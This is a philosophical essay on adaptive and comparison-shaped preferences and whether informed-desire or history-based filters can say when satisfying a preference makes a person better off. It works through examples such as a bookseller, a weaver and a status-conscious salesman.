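Suppose somebody offers the young woman who gave up medicine a free place at medical school. She thinks about it seriously and says no. She now enjoys running a bookshop, and medicine doesn't interest her. Her preferences really have shrunk to fit her options, so a defender of the simple theory has to say that she is not badly off.

One defence is that adapting is often sensible. Most people come to like the food they grew up with and the kind of work they were able to get, and few people think they should distrust these preferences. Nussbaum herself accepts, as Begon notes, that it is often good for adults to give up a childhood dream of becoming the best opera singer or basketball player in the world. If the bookseller considers how she came to like her work and is still glad to do it, she has as much reason to carry on as anyone else who likes their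 job, even though other people once limited her choices.

That seems right as advice about what she should do now, but it doesn't show that she is as well off as she would have been with more options. If the fox enjoys raspberries and can't reach the grapes, he should eat the raspberries, but he might have enjoyed the grapes more. Asking whether she is glad on reflection is an imperfect test, because her reflection may also have adapted, as in Friedman's example of the obedient wife.

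Terlazzo (2018), in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, considers transformative experiences, which change a person so deeply that different things become good for her. After such a change, the life she has adapted to may be better for her than the alternatives would now be. But her earlier self may still have been better served by a different change, one that did not lead to an adaptive preference. Terlazzo argues that both claims hold on all the most widely defended accounts of well-being.

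The bookseller might now be worse off if she left the bookshop for medical school, because she would give up work she loves for work that bores her. But at eighteen, she might have done much better to train as a doctor and grow to love medicine. On this view, nobody should push her into medicine today, but the medical school should admit the women who are eighteen now. This view is more helpful than adding up welfare in Elster's way, because it gives different advice about people who have already changed and people who haven't.

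Terlazzo's view also seems to work for wants that grow. In Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin's example, a woman buys a small house in a wealthy neighbourhood. Before she buys it, a friend might reasonably advise her to stay in her apartment building. Once she has lived in the neighbourhood for ten years and her wants have changed, a larger house may really be better for her, but the friend's advice was still good at the time.

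The view is harder to apply to someone who never had a different preference. Suppose the bookseller has a younger sister whose parents and teachers taught her from infancy that medicine was for men. At eighteen she doesn't want to be a doctor, and she never has. We can still say she would have been better off with another upbringing, but we can't support this by pointing to what she used to prefer. She prefers the life she has, though if she had become a doctor she might now prefer that life instead. A defender of the simple theory needs some way to compare how satisfied she is with how satisfied she would have been as a doctor. Critics think no such comparison could capture everything she has lost.

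### Disability and the risk of misjudging other people's lives

Observers can also be wrong about step 4, the claim that the person is badly off. In *The Minority Body* (2016), the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues that physical disability, like being gay or male, is in itself neutral for well-being. Much of her evidence is testimony from disabled people who value being disabled. Sceptics reply that these people have merely adapted.

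Barnes discusses an account, drawn from Sen and Nussbaum, on which a preference is adaptive if it results from limited options and is for something worse than the alternatives. She gives three reasons not to apply it wholesale to disabled people. First, if limited options were enough to discredit a preference, we would also have to distrust men who are content with being men, since they cannot get pregnant or give birth. Second, calling disability worse than the alternatives assumes what the sceptic is supposed to prove. Third, dismissing disabled people's testimony wrongs them by giving them less credence than other speakers because of the stigma attached to their group.

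Stephen Campbell and Joseph Stramondo, who reviewed the book, largely agree with Barnes, but worry that if the second argument prevents sceptics from assuming that disabled people have adapted to something bad, it may also prevent her from assuming that they haven't. She could reply that we normally trust what people say about their own lives unless we have a reason not to, so the burden of proof is on the sceptic. This seems fair when someone says that she values being deaf, but less convincing when she says that deafness has not made her worse off. That claim involves a comparison with a life she may never have had, though a hearing person who has never been deaf is no better placed to make it.

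People who become disabled as adults have lived both with and without a disability. But Campbell and Stramondo point out that becoming disabled often brings substantial hardship, so even these people's experience doesn't cleanly separate the effects of being disabled from those of the transition. The panel studies of adaptation to disability also reflect this hardship, along with the effects of discrimination and poor access. Barnes's view is compatible with this. In her *Precis of The Minority Body*, she accepts that disability may often or always cause some harm, and claims only that it does not by itself make a life better or worse. She says that in most cases where disabled people speak positively about being disabled, we are not justified in diagnosing adaptive preferences.

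The exceptions may often concern how society treats disabled people. Begon discusses an earlier argument by Barnes, who distrusts preferences that come from social wrongs, such as an abused wife's, but trusts those that come from facts about the person herself, and she counts disability as such a fact. Begon objects that much of what makes deafness disabling comes from schools and employers that cater only for hearing people. Many deaf people say that being deaf enriches their lives, but few say this about being shut out of a job. So a deaf woman's delight in sign language should not count as adaptation merely because hearing people would miss music. If she says she doesn't mind being unable to find work, there is more reason to ask what she would do if an employer made her a good offer.

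### Which cases survive

Vasanti, Jayamma and the women in Andhra Pradesh probably don't refute the simple theory, because they seem to have preferred better treatment, food or pay all along. The widows' reports about their health don't show that they preferred poor health. A contented disabled person is a counterexample only if we have independent evidence that she is worse off.

The bookseller is a better example, because she would turn down the option she once wanted. Terlazzo can explain what the bookseller lost at eighteen without denying that her present life suits her. But a preference theorist who looks only at what the bookseller wants now will miss that loss.

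Her younger sister is a harder case for the simple theory. She would also refuse the place at medical school, but she never wanted one, so no preference of hers was ever frustrated. The wife who would turn down equal pay is in the same position if she has always thought that way. If these women are badly off, the simple theory cannot explain why in terms of their actual preferences, past or present.

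Idealising the lawyer's preferences would not remove the wants she acquired through upward comparison if she now ranks money and time differently. Suppose that at twenty-five she would have refused to work seventy hours a week for $150,000, and now she would gladly work eighty for $300,000. She isn't making the best of bad options, and she may have no false beliefs about money or work. She is well short of what she now wants, though by her earlier preferences she has far more money than she needed and far too little time.

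## What full information and clear thinking remove from a preference, and what they leave

Whether counting only the lawyer's idealised preferences would change anything depends on what idealising involves. Philosophers describe it as a procedure in which a person starts with her current wants, takes in more information, thinks it over under certain rules, and ends up with wants that may be different.

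The idea goes back to the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who considered defining a person's good as what she would desire if she had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual", of what getting it would be like. The forecast has to be emotional because someone can know that a long commute is tiring without knowing how tired she will feel. As Heathwood notes, Sidgwick ultimately did not accept this definition, but it inspired John Rawls's view that a person's good depends on the plan of life she would choose after careful reflection on all the relevant facts.

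### Three procedures

Richard Brandt worked out a detailed version in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He called it cognitive psychotherapy, although it consists only of reflection. *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (Velleman, 1988) describes the process. A person draws on the science of her day, other publicly accessible evidence and logic. She picks out every piece of information that would affect the desire and repeatedly brings it vividly to mind. According to *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* (Sennett), Brandt excluded rewards, relaxation exercises, evaluative language and the influence of prestigious people, because these might introduce somebody else's values. He counts a desire as irrational if it would not survive this process, and as rational otherwise.

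Suppose the householder now wants five rooms instead of three, and would have to work ten more hours a week to pay for them. Under Brandt's procedure, she would imagine coming home late every evening, and living with the extra rooms after two years, when she had stopped noticing them. She would do this repeatedly, perhaps whenever she caught herself staring at the palace. Nobody would be allowed to tell her that envy is ugly. After some weeks, she might want the rooms less, or just as much as before.

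The result depends partly on how she acquired the want. Brandt accepted that people learn some desires so firmly in childhood that nothing will extinguish them, and by his definition these desires are rational. Sennett objects that this makes a compulsive eater's desire for food rational even if he fully understands the danger. The objection seems especially serious for wants that come from comparison. If the householder started to envy palaces last year, learning the facts might remove the want. If her parents taught her at the age of four to rank families by their houses, the same facts might have no effect, and her want would pass Brandt's test. The test may therefore be most likely to pass the wants that social conditioning has instilled most deeply. *Brandt's Instrumentalism* makes the related criticism that his procedure separates psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones,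 not rational from irrational ones.

In Peter Railton's version, the informed self is in effect an adviser to the actual one. In the definition that Loeb (1995) quotes, a person's good is "what he would want himself to want" if he looked at his present situation with full and vivid information and made no errors of reasoning. This deals with an objection by the philosopher James Griffin, whom Heathwood discusses. If Griffin knew everything about caviar, he might want it, but giving him caviar now wouldn't benefit him, because he hasn't acquired the taste. An informed Griffin could love caviar and still not want his actual self to get any.

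The householder's adviser might, among other things, want the actual householder to have five rooms, or to stop caring about the palace and keep her evenings free. Murphy (1999) points out that Railton's definition, unlike Sidgwick's or Brandt's, concerns what a person wants to want. That makes it well suited to wants shaped by social comparison, since a person may be better off without a want even if satisfying it would please her. But Heathwood explains that an adviser might look down on her ignorant actual self and wish her ill. Requiring the adviser to aim at the actual person's good would be circular, because the adviser's wishes are supposed to define that good.

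In *Equality and Equal Opportunity for Welfare*, Arneson (1989) defines a person's ideally considered preferences as those she would have after thinking thoroughly and calmly, with all the pertinent information and no mistakes in reasoning. He counts only what she wants for her own advantage and for its own sake. Her first-best preferences are the ones she would form if deliberation could correct her actual preferences at no cost. Her second-best preferences also take account of how strongly she would resist the correction, what it would cost to educate her out of that resistance, and how likely anyone is to do so. In Arneson's example, a man's first-best preferences include reading Shelley, but he has a fixed taste for cheap thrills, so a friend choosing his birthday present should probably buy him a bottle of jug wine.

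The householder's first-best preference might be to keep her three rooms and forget about the palace. If she will never manage to forget it, her second-best preference might be for five rooms. Arneson uses second-best preferences to compare people's opportunities, so her habit of comparison can still count if it is hard enough to break, even if she would want to drop it after reflection. This is sensible for a friend buying a present but more awkward for a government, whose own actions partly determine how likely people's habits are to change.

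### Sorting the householder's reasons

All three procedures should agree on many cases, and the result depends mainly on why she wants the bigger house.

| Why she wants five rooms | What she learns | What probably happens to the want |
|---|---|---|
| She expects to be much more satisfied for good | Much of the gain will fade | It weakens and may disappear |
| She thinks her house is the smallest on the street | Half the houses are smaller | It disappears |
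| The most expensive houses get the places at the good school | She was right | It stays |
| A neighbour's study showed her how useful a spare room is | She was right | It stays |
| She wants no less than her neighbours have | Nothing that bears on this | It may stay |

Idealisation helps most when a preference rests on a false forecast. Correcting projection bias removes only the part of the preference that depended on the mistake. With a perfect forecast, the woman who accepted longer hours for a 25% raise would turn the job down. If the raise's lasting benefit had outweighed the burden of the longer hours, she would take the job with or without the forecast.

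Correcting a person's mistake about her rank can strengthen her desire for more as well as weaken it. Someone who thinks her house is average may learn that it is among the smallest, and want a bigger one for the first time. The Norwegian study measured happiness, not wants, but it gives reason to doubt that people who know more about each other's incomes will care less about them. A fully informed person would know how she compared with others in every aspect of life, much as the Norwegian website let people compare incomes.

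Wanting a school place is different because it doesn't rest on a mistake. A fully informed mother knows that the families' extra spending on houses is wasteful, but she also knows that her child may lose his place if she alone spends less, so learning more about the system won't change her mind.

It is harder to predict whether full information and clear thinking would remove a wish to keep up for its own sake. The householder might vividly imagine having the best house on the street and find that it does not appeal to her, or that it is just as delightful as she had hoped. She might learn that natural selection made people care about relative position, as Frank suggests, but learning the cause of a want need not weaken it. Most people know roughly why humans like sugar, and they still like it. To exclude her wish for rank because it is envious, we have to launder her preferences as well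 as idealise them.

Similar distinctions apply to wants that have shrunk, and the bookseller's younger sister is the hardest case. Evidence that women make good doctors would correct her belief that medicine is for men, but a distaste for medicine that she acquired in infancy might remain, and Brandt would then have to call that distaste rational. Railton's procedure is more promising, because an informed version of her who knew how much she could come to love medicine might want her to want it. But this informed self still starts from the sister's dispositions, and if nothing about a doctor's life appeals to her, describing it more fully may not help.

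### A fully informed worker in an arms race

Suppose the worker in Model 2 learns everything about her situation, including that everybody would be better off if they all worked half the time. She will still work 2/3 of the time as long as the others do, because cutting back alone would make her worse off. Her original choice did not rest on a mistake that more information could correct.

In Model 3, by contrast, she works a third of the time instead of half once she foresees that her standard will rise with her earnings. Idealisation can therefore cut her hours when her standard depends on her own income, but not when she is keeping up with other people.

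Her preferences offer a solution to the arms race only if we look at how she ranks whole societies. She prefers one where everyone works half the time to one where everyone works 2/3 of the time. A government that tried to satisfy each person's informed preference about her own hours would leave everybody at 2/3. If it let people vote on a common working week instead, they would all choose the shorter one, at least in this model, where they are all alike. She didn't need more information to have that preference, but she could act on it only when the choice was about everyone's hours.

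### Whom does a fully informed person compare herself with?

So far, the idealised worker has had the same reference group as the actual one, but she might not keep it. The householder minds having three rooms because she sees a palace every day. Her fully informed self would have an equally vivid idea of huts, tower blocks, and palaces much grander than the one next door. Her reference group might then include every life she could have led, or she might stop comparing herself with any particular group. Brandt's, Railton's and Arneson's definitions do not settle this.

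In Model 2, a worker who compares herself with people who consume C works 0.5 + 0.25C of the time. If she has no reference group, she works half the time. If she compares herself with her actual neighbours, who consume 2/3, she works 2/3 of the time. If she compares herself with people living the richest lives she knows, who consume almost 1, she works nearly three quarters of the time. She could be fully informed and make no errors in all three cases. Someone who wanted to act on her idealised preferences would therefore have to choose a reference group for her, and that choice might matter more than the information.

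Being used to a certain income causes the same difficulty. Aspirations rise with experience, so a person who knew vividly what it is like to live on $5 million a year might find $50,000 miserable. But she would know life on $500 just as vividly, and might find $50,000 plentiful.

One could reply that people can know about a life without comparing their own with it. Most people know that billionaires exist, but few seem to judge their own homes by what billionaires have. Some evidence supports this. Luttmer and Stutzer both found that neighbours' incomes mattered more to people who had contact with their neighbours, and McBride's students compared themselves with players who had faced the same odds. But forecasting how another life would feel seems closer to having contact with it than to hearing about it. And if people compare themselves with those who resemble them, the fully informed householder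 has a demanding comparison group in the women she might have been, who include a surgeon and perhaps the owner of the palace.

Railton's distinction between the adviser's point of view and that of the person advised allows a better reply. The adviser is advising a woman who will go on living next to the palace and being bothered by it, rather than choosing a house for herself. She knows that woman's reference group, so her advice should allow for the actual neighbours.

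This specifies whose comparisons the adviser should take into account, but not how much weight she would give them. An adviser used to palaces may pity anyone with three rooms and think five worth any number of working hours, while one who has stopped comparing herself with anyone may find the wish for five rooms baffling. She can't weigh keeping up with the neighbours against free evenings without some attitude to keeping up, and the theory has to explain where that attitude comes from.

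### Can anyone take in all her possible lives?

Some philosophers doubt that anyone could be fully informed. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, describes the ideal as a "birds-eye point of view" from which a person would know what each of her possible lives would be like, and doubts that anybody could have such a view. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the full-information approach is unworkable. In one of his examples, a woman who wanted to compare all the first kisses she might have had would need to experience each of them, but after one, none of the others could be her first.

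Contentment may work in a similar way. Never having seen a palace may be part of what it is like to be happy in a small house among small houses. Someone who knows about palaces cannot find out what that happiness is like by moving into the small house. The same holds for any life whose feel depends on what the person living it is used to.

She might avoid this by living the lives one after another, with amnesia in between. Each first kiss would then feel like her first, and in the small house she would compare herself only with her neighbours there. But she would need her memories back to say which life she preferred, and once they all returned, she would again have every reference group at once, or none. She would also remember thousands of childhoods, and it is hard to see why the tastes of someone so unusual should determine what is good for an ordinary householder.

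If the memories did not return, somebody else would have to compare the lives using her reports from each one. That person would then face the problem idealising was supposed to help with, which is working out what a lower rating in one life meant, as with the householder's fall from 8 to 6.

Even a single fact can be difficult to present fairly. Velleman objects to Brandt's procedure because the same information can affect people's desires differently depending on how they represent it to themselves. The householder could learn about the longer hours from a line in a contract or from a film of her children eating supper without her. The film would probably do more to put her off. A film of the children playing happily in their own bedrooms would do the opposite. Both films could be accurate, and making them more vivid would not show which one should guide her choice.

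Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, suggests an answer to this, although he is mainly replying to a different objection. He thinks the information should give a person an accurate understanding of what an option would be like, and that vividness matters only as far as it serves that purpose. The householder should therefore see both films, and if she would miss supper five nights a week while the children played in their bedrooms once a week, she should see the supper film far more often. This rules out many lopsided presentations, but some difficulty remains because accurate films can still differ in music or camera angles.

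One reply to the worry about surveying every life is that the householder is choosing between three rooms and five, so she needs only two good forecasts. A definition can also be useful without deciding every case. People disagree about whether some heads are bald, but that doesn't cast doubt on the clear cases. If two very different lives cannot be ranked, perhaps neither is better for her.

That reply works well for careers as different as a nun's and a racing driver's. It works less well for social comparison, where the uncertainty affects ordinary decisions. Most people would expect a theory of well-being to help decide whether the worker in Model 2 should work half the time or three quarters of it, and this is not a borderline question. Still, none of these objections has convinced everyone. Fifteen years after calling the approach unworkable, Sobel wrote that informed-desire accounts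 of well-being were still the most plausible available, though he admitted that serious criticisms remained.

### Why idealise at all?

David Enoch raised a more basic objection in *Why Idealize?* (2005), which Sobel's later article answers. Enoch compares idealising someone's desires to putting a new battery in a watch. We do this so that the watch shows the right time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the right time were whatever the watch showed, there would be no point in changing the battery. Similarly, if a person's desires make things good for her, Enoch asks why anyone should improve them first. He suspects that theorists idealise because they already have views about what is good for people and want their theory to match them.

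One answer Enoch considers is that idealised theories fit our judgements better, but he thinks a theory needs more to recommend it than that. Another is that we ordinarily trust our desires more when we know what we are choosing. Enoch replies that we do so because we believe there are independent facts about value and think that knowledge helps us find them. He concedes that a theorist who openly proposes to revise our ordinary idea of value is in a better position. As Sobel points out, many defenders of idealisation present their theories this way, so the concession weakens Enoch's conclusion.

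Sobel's main reply uses a test of which ice cream someone likes best. A careful tester would have the taster clean her palate between flavours, make sure she was equally hungry each time, and vary the order. The tester can do all this without knowing which flavour will win. These steps let the taster find out what each flavour is really like, and her own liking then decides which is best. In the same way, Sobel thinks, a desire that rests on a false picture of something is not a desire for that thing as it is. Someone who cares about satisfying desires therefore has a reason of her own to prefer informed ones.

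Enoch also argues that what is good for a person must engage her as she actually is, not just an improved version of her. Sobel answers that a person who would love butter pecan ice cream if she tried it need not feel alienated from it just because she doesn't want it yet. Similarly, a visitor who asks local people where to eat doesn't worry that their answers will give her desires that aren't her own.

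This seems a good defence of idealisation, but it also shows how little idealisation removes. The woman who wanted the raise because she expected its effects to last was mistaken about what it would do for her. A man who wants to earn more than his brother, and knows exactly how that will feel, has made no such mistake, so Sobel's reason for correcting her desire doesn't apply to his.

The ice cream test also suggests an answer to part of the problem about reference groups. A tester removes the taste of toothpaste because it would distort the flavour. If the householder toured a palace on holiday and her own rooms have looked small ever since, the comparison may similarly distort her idea of what living in them will be like once the holiday is over. But if the palace is next door, she will see it every day, and a forecast that left it out would be wrong. An accurate forecast of each option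 should therefore include the people she would compare herself with if she chose it.

After making both forecasts, she still has to decide between them, and her present outlook can conflict with the one she would acquire. Voorhoeve, in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, uses this conflict against Arneson's standard. Paul, who has an artist's preferences, is fully informed and reasons perfectly. He can go to art school and become a struggling artist, or go to business school, acquire a banker's preferences and become a successful banker. Voorhoeve scores how attractive Paul finds each outcome, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A score of 0.3 means that Paul finds the outcome exactly as attractive as a 30% chance of the best outcome and a 70% chance of the worst. With his artist's preferences, Paul gives life as a contented banker 0.3. Once he is a banker, he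 gives the same life 1.

The lawyer, who would once have refused the hours she now accepts, may be in the same position. Arneson proposes that when people revise their values through better deliberation, the new values should count for more than the old. That would help if she had thought more clearly at one age than at the other. But she may have been equally well informed and clear-headed at both, and changed only because she spent fifteen years among other lawyers.

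Voorhoeve sees drawbacks in either choice. Judging the banker's life by the preferences Paul will have ignores his present interest in what kind of person he becomes, while judging it by his current preferences ignores what he will think of his life while he is living it. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* sides with the person who is leading the life, and treats as irrelevant how she would have felt about it if she had never led it. For the householder, this has the advantage of giving each house a definite reference group. But it also means giving up the idea that her preference between two lives determines which is better for her, which is the idea idealised preferences were meant to make work.

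Heathwood suggests that preference theorists may not need to idealise. On his view, the man who is allergic to cherries does gain something by getting the pie he longs for, but he is worse off overall because being ill frustrates many of his later desires. Likewise, the woman with the raise gets the money she wanted but misses her free evenings for years afterwards. This deals with bad forecasts without an imaginary adviser, and so avoids the question of whom the adviser compares herself with. Lemaire (2020), in *Subjectivism without Idealization and Adaptive Preferences*, goes further and argues that adaptive preferences are themselves a reason not to idealise. But a theory that counts actual desires also counts the ones people pick up from their neighbours. If the lawyer still wants $300,000 once she has it, and doesn't miss the evenings she gave up, the simple theory gives her wish full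 weight, just as the idealised theory does.

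## Tests that look at where a preference came from or what it is for

The lawyer's wish for $300,000 may not rest on a mistake, in which case correcting her mistakes won't remove it. Philosophers have proposed other ways to decide which preferences count. Some look at how a preference arose, some exclude preferences because of their content, and some judge a person's life by a standard that doesn't depend on what she wants. Each proposal can fail by excluding preferences that should count or by counting preferences that shouldn't.

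Two examples make the filters easier to compare. A weaver wanted to go to secondary school when she was eleven, but the only one nearby was for boys. She is now thirty-five and can barely read. A charity offers her free evening classes with childcare, and nobody would mind if she went, but she says she is happy at her loom and has no use for lessons. A salesman earns $60,000 on a street where most people earn about $55,000. He began to care about earning more than his neighbours after he moved there, and he has just turned down a more pleasant job because its $50,000 salary would have put him behind them.

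### Does the ranking reverse?

Elster proposed the condition that if a person prefers x to y under one set of feasible options, she must not prefer y to x under another. She may become indifferent between the two. This allows character planning, since someone can raise her opinion of what she has until it equals her opinion of what she lost.

At eleven, the weaver preferred school to the loom. After the school turned her away, she came to prefer the loom. The condition rules out this new preference, but it would have allowed her to become indifferent between the two.

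It may also block people who have learned something. Perhaps the weaver discovered at the loom that she had a gift for designing patterns. Her ranking reversed after she lost the school place, but the loss only gave her the occasion to find this out. Elster objects to reversals that happen merely because the feasible set changed, so anyone who applies his condition needs to know why the ranking changed, and can't learn that from the two rankings alone. One could reopen the option and see whether the old ranking returns. The weaver has had such an offer and still says no, which is some evidence that she isn't just making do, though twenty-four years of habit could produce the same answer.

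The test misses a girl who never wanted to go to school, because she has no earlier ranking to reverse. It also misses the salesman. His move changed whom he saw every day, but he could have taken the pleasanter job before or after it. In Mongin's notation, his ranking depends on the state of the world and not on the actions open to him.

We could extend the condition so that a ranking must not reverse merely because other people's consumption changed. The worker in Model 2 would violate it, unless we describe her options as including what others consume. The extended condition would also rule out the preference of a man who didn't want a telephone until his friends got them, even though he isn't trying to keep up with them. He wants one because a telephone is more useful when there are people to call.

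### Could she accept the explanation?

Colburn defines autonomy as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living in accordance with that decision. Deciding for oneself has two conditions. The person must endorse the value, at least in the sense that she would judge it worth pursuing if she thought about it. Her reflection must also be independent, meaning free from influences that stop the decision from being hers. Colburn argues that reflection fails the independence condition when a preference has a hidden explanation like the one he finds in the fox's case.

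He illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Roger Crisp. A cinema flashes single frames of an ice-cream advert during a film, and in the interval people want ice cream and think they want it for the taste. If they found out about the advert, they might reject the desire or find their own reasons for having an ice cream. Either way, the advert would no longer explain a desire that they sincerely held. This differs from ordinary ignorance of causes. A woman may never have noticed that she took up the harp because her aunt played it, but she could notice this and go on playing for the same reason.

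In *Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective* (2015), Colburn extends the idea from autonomy to well-being, proposing that satisfying a preference improves a person's life only if the preference has no such covert explanation.

The filter blocks the weaver's preference if she says that books are a waste of time and believes this only because the school refused her. It allows her preference if she says, "I couldn't go to school, so I learned to love weaving, and now I do love it." That seems a sensible way to distinguish self-deception from coming to terms with something.

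The filter works less well for the salesman. If he says openly that he wants to be ahead of his neighbours, his preference passes. But suppose he says he works for his children's security, when the real explanation is his neighbours' new cars, and he would be ashamed to admit it. The filter may then block his preference. So frank status-seeking is more likely to pass than embarrassed status-seeking, even though the desire is the same and may be stronger in the frank case.

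Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, replies that Colburn's argument does not show that anything is wrong with preferences formed in this way. The argument seems especially weak when applied to well-being. Suppose a man takes up running because an advert linked running shoes to his unconscious desire for adventure, and he runs for years and feels better for it. If satisfying a preference with a covert explanation does a person no good, he gains nothing from satisfying his wish to run until somebody tells him about the advert and he decides to keep running because he enjoys it. After that, the same runs benefit him. It is easier to believe that learning about the advert made him more autonomous than that it made running good for him.

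### Did injustice shape it?

In *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, Enoch (2020) asks a moral question about a preference's history. His main example is a woman in a patriarchal society who starves herself so that her husband and sons can eat more than they need. She may endorse this preference, and endorse her endorsement of it, without inner conflict. Enoch thinks this lack of conflict can show how deep the oppression goes.

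He thinks a preference lacks autonomy, whatever its content, if conditions that violated the person's rights shaped it in the appropriate way. Another woman might make the same sacrifice out of love in a society where nobody expected it, and he sees no failure of autonomy there. But if someone used unjust means to replace a person's bad preferences with good ones, the new ones would still not be fully her own. The fox's dislike of grapes passes this test, but it would fail if the fox had been entitled to the grapes and someone had taken them away.

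The words "in the appropriate way" matter because a preference can be partly caused by injustice and still seem to be the person's own. Enoch imagines being kidnapped and locked up for years in a room with little in it but a piano. He learns to love playing, and still loves it after his release. The kidnapping helped cause this preference, but its injustice has so little to do with the music that the preference seems to be his own. Enoch admits that he cannot fully explain how this case differs from those in which injustice does undermine autonomy. He also treats autonomy as a matter of degree, so a preference is less autonomous if the injustice was more serious or did more to shape it. And he allows that a person can later make a preference her own, perhaps by understanding where it came from and endorsing it anyway.

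A school that turns girls away wrongs them, so the weaver's preference fails the test unless she has since made it her own. But suppose she had grown up in a mountain village too small for a secondary school, through nobody's fault. Enoch says that if poverty has led someone to settle for very little, but there was no injustice and no inner conflict, his preferences may have no autonomy deficit at all. Two women with the same schooling, work and contentment can therefore get different results. This makes sense if we are asking whether somebody wronged them, but it is odd if we are asking which is better off.

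Enoch largely separates these questions himself. He says that if preferences are like itches, their history makes no difference to the value of scratching. He doubts that a preference theory of well-being could have a good reason to consider history, because the assumptions that would make history relevant would also make an objective theory more attractive. He does claim that a life is better if the person is in part its author, and that choices based on preferences shaped by injustice do not add this value. The weaver may therefore benefit from getting what she wants but still lack the value of being in part the author of her life.

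*When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?* (Pettigrew 2024) offers a counterexample. A gay man in a severely homophobic society likes to solve his problems alone. He can't stop police intimidation or street attacks by himself, so he grudgingly joins an activist group. He comes to value working with them, and would now choose it even if he could succeed alone. Oppression directly shaped this preference, but it is hard to believe that his activism isn't his own.

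Pettigrew also suspects that Enoch's test is circular. A society might lead women to be moderately altruistic and men to be moderately self-centred, and then offer each the roles that suit them. Whether that society is oppressive depends partly on whether the preferences it satisfies are suspect, but on Enoch's test, whether they are suspect depends on whether the society is oppressive. The circularity seems less of a problem in the weaver's case, because we don't have to examine what girls later came to want before we can recognise that a school wrongs them by excluding them.

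In *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (2026), on the Blog of the APA, Pettigrew looks more closely at how unjust pressure works. Holt has never wanted children, but agrees to have one because of social stigma and pressure from a partner. Looking after the child changes how Holt sees parenthood, so that games that once seemed dull and repetitive now seem part of forming a bond. If Holt later agrees to a second child, Pettigrew thinks this consent is fully effective, because the pressure forced Holt to experience parenthood but left Holt free to judge it. He contrasts this with two other cases. Some people adopt the preferences their society demands so that they won't slip up and be punished, and the threat leaves them little room to make up their own minds. Others hear only one view of what is valuable, which gives them too little to base a judgement on.

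This distinction helps us assess the weaver's preferences. If she learned what is good about weaving through years of close attention, her love of it may be as much her own as Holt's love of parenthood. If her father hit her whenever she mentioned school, or everyone told her that girls couldn't learn, her dislike of lessons is more suspect. However, she has long experience of weaving and hardly any of schooling, so her attention to weaving can explain why she values it but gives her little basis for ranking it above an education.

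The salesman passes Enoch's test unless the inequality on his street wrongs him. Someone who thinks the salesman's pay is unfairly low might say that injustice helped shape his wants. Enoch accepts that, on some theories of justice, many of our preferences are not fully autonomous, and he regards this as a worry about politics, not about his theory. But it means we have to decide which inequalities are unjust before we can use the test to find out whether comparison has corrupted the salesman's preferences.

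### Is adaptation the problem at all?

Nearly all tastes have social causes, so a filter that removed every preference other people had shaped would leave the weaver with almost none. A history filter therefore has to specify which causes disqualify a preference. Elster points to a mere lack of options, Colburn to causes the person could not acknowledge, and Enoch to injustice. Once a theorist has chosen one of these causes, it is unclear whether adaptation still matters.

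Dorsey (2018), in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, takes no position on whether the usual examples are problematic, but argues that if they are, it can't be because they are adaptive. A comparison shows why this is plausible. Suppose the weaver's brother had a place at the school, found the lessons boring and left at eleven. He too can barely read and doesn't mind. If his lack of schooling is bad for him, adaptation isn't needed to explain why hers is bad for her. If only her case troubles us, the obvious difference is that the school wronged her and not him. Either way, it doesn't help much to add that her preference is adaptive, though that fact might still alert us to look for a harm or a wrong.

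Lemaire thinks theorists should not appeal to ideal conditions of autonomy, or to any other condition, to erase or replace adapted attitudes. He holds that something is good for a person to the extent that she actually has a favourable attitude towards it. In *A Stringent but Critical Actualist Subjectivism about Well-Being* (2016), he had already argued that a subjective theory should not be implicitly paternalist, and that we can criticise people's actual attitudes from within. So he would count the weaver's contentment. But he also argues that the well-being of people with adapted attitudes need not be limited to fulfilling those attitudes.

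One way this could work is by appealing to the person's other wants. The weaver may want to read her daughter's letters and check what the yarn merchant charges her, and someone could argue for evening classes because they would help with both. The salesman may want to have supper with his children, which the pleasanter job would allow. In both cases the criticism draws on the person's own concerns, so nobody has to imagine what an ideally autonomous version of them would say.

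This approach avoids deciding which causes of a preference are respectable. But it is less useful in the case of Enoch's starving woman if everything else she wants also fits her sacrifice, or in the salesman's case if he would happily miss supper to stay ahead.

### Is wanting to keep up a form of envy?

Unlike the history filters, Harsanyi's exclusion of sadism, envy, resentment and malice was meant to determine which preferences a utilitarian should include when adding up the good of society. He reasoned that our moral commitments to others rest on goodwill and human sympathy, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help him hurt another out of malice. On this argument, a sadist could still benefit from getting what he wants.

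The weaver's preference passes because it is hostile to nobody. The salesman's is harder to classify. Rawls describes envy as hostility towards other people's greater good even when their good fortune takes nothing away from us. An envious person would accept a loss himself if that reduced their advantage. The mother who competes for a place at the good school would gain if her neighbours became poorer, but she isn't envious by this standard, because their spending disadvantages her child.

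Whether the salesman is envious depends on what he would do to stay ahead. Suppose a new neighbour earns $70,000, and the salesman could secretly spend $1,000 to cut the neighbour's income to $55,000. In Model 1, with a = 0.5 and b = 0.3, spending the $1,000 would lower his satisfaction by about 0.008. If the neighbour is the only person he compares himself with, the neighbour's loss would raise it by about 0.072. He would be more satisfied overall, but he might be appalled by the suggestion. A formula for satisfaction shows only how he would feel, and many people who would feel better if their neighbours lost money have no wish to make it happen.

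It also matters whether the salesman wants to be ahead or just not behind. Everyone on the street can avoid being behind if they all earn the same, but they can't all be ahead. A wish that everyone could satisfy at once is hard to call antisocial. The salesman wants to out-earn the others, so his wish requires them to earn less than he does, but a chess player who wants to win also needs somebody else to lose.

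If Harsanyi's filter covers every complaint about other people having more, it removes too much. When a woman resents her employer for paying men more for lighter work, her complaint is comparative, and resentment is among the attitudes Harsanyi excludes. Yet she is objecting to unfair treatment, and a utilitarian who ignored her complaint would miss one of the best reasons for changing her pay.

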